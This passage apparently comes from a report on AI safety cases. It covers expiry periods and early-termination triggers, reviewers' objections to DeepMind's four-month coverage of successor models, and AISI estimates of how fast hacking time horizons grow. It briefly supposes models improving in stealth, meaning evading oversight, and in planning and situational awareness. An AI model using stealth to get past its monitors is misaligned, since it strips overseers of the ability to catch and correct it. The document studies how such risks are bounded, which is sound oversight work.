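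An expiry date deals with changes after the test. Even if a model stays the same, attackers may find better ways to use it, and as computing gets cheaper, more of them can afford a lot of it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a safety case should cover a fixed period, after which the developer needs a new assessment. They also want auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval at once if it doesn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries already maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until the system goes out of service.

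DeepMind's case was also meant to cover immediate successors to the tested models, but only for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable. They also objected that developers were working to improve some of the abilities DeepMind had assumed were missing, since planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

AISI had estimated that time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, which would make them about 1.8 times as long after four months. If stealth improved at a similar rate, a case covering successors would need at least that much margin, in addition to any allowance for weak elicitation. The margin might have to be even wider, because AISI also found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster when it used the larger budget.

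A safety case needs more than an expiry date, because a model can change the day after a test. The reviewers recommend that the case also list the events that would end it early, such as a model update, a new use or an unexpected jump in test results. The developer also has to decide in advance what it will do when the case lapses. If the model stays available on the same terms while the developer prepares a new case, the expiry date has no effect on the people using it.
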